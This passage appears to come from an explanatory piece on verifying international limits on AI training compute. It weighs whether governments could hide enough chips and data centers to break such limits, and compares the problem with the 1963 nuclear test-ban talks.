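Under the strictest limit, a single container could commit a violation in half a year, so observing data centers from outside would be almost useless. Under the loosest limit, a government would need about 46,000 chips to break it within a year.

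Some people think hidden computing could reach that scale because so many chips have already been sold. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others, but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. They also think nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A state could power such sites without the public grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that one naval reactor can supply tens of megawatts or more.

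The other view is that large amounts of computing are hard to hide for long. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that a large site's chillers reveal it. Splitting the chips among small sites removes that clue but adds staff, suppliers and network connections, any of which could expose the project. If each of 20 sites had an independent 5 percent chance of discovery in a year, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one was discovered. Baker and colleagues would add whistleblower programs and staff interviews, though they call the effectiveness of both unclear. Whistleblowing would depend on the number and loyalty of accomplices, and interviews on whether accomplices could lie without being caught.

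Koopmanschap and Barten also note that a working count of new chips would leave inspectors with only the old stock to find. That stock would age and break down, but better training methods could offset some of the loss. By one estimate, the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, 10,000 hidden chips could do two years from now what would take 90,000 today.

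If monitors count new chips at the factory, the second view seems stronger for the loosest limits, which a government could break within a year only by using tens of thousands of chips. The first view seems stronger for limits that 10,000 chips could break in weeks, because a few small sites would be enough to break them.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* compares the problem with the test-ban talks of 1963. Instruments could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, and the American and Soviet governments disagreed about inspections. The article argues that their positions reflected political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. They eventually signed a treaty that did not cover underground tests. Governments could similarly ban only training runs that require enough chips for outsiders to notice.
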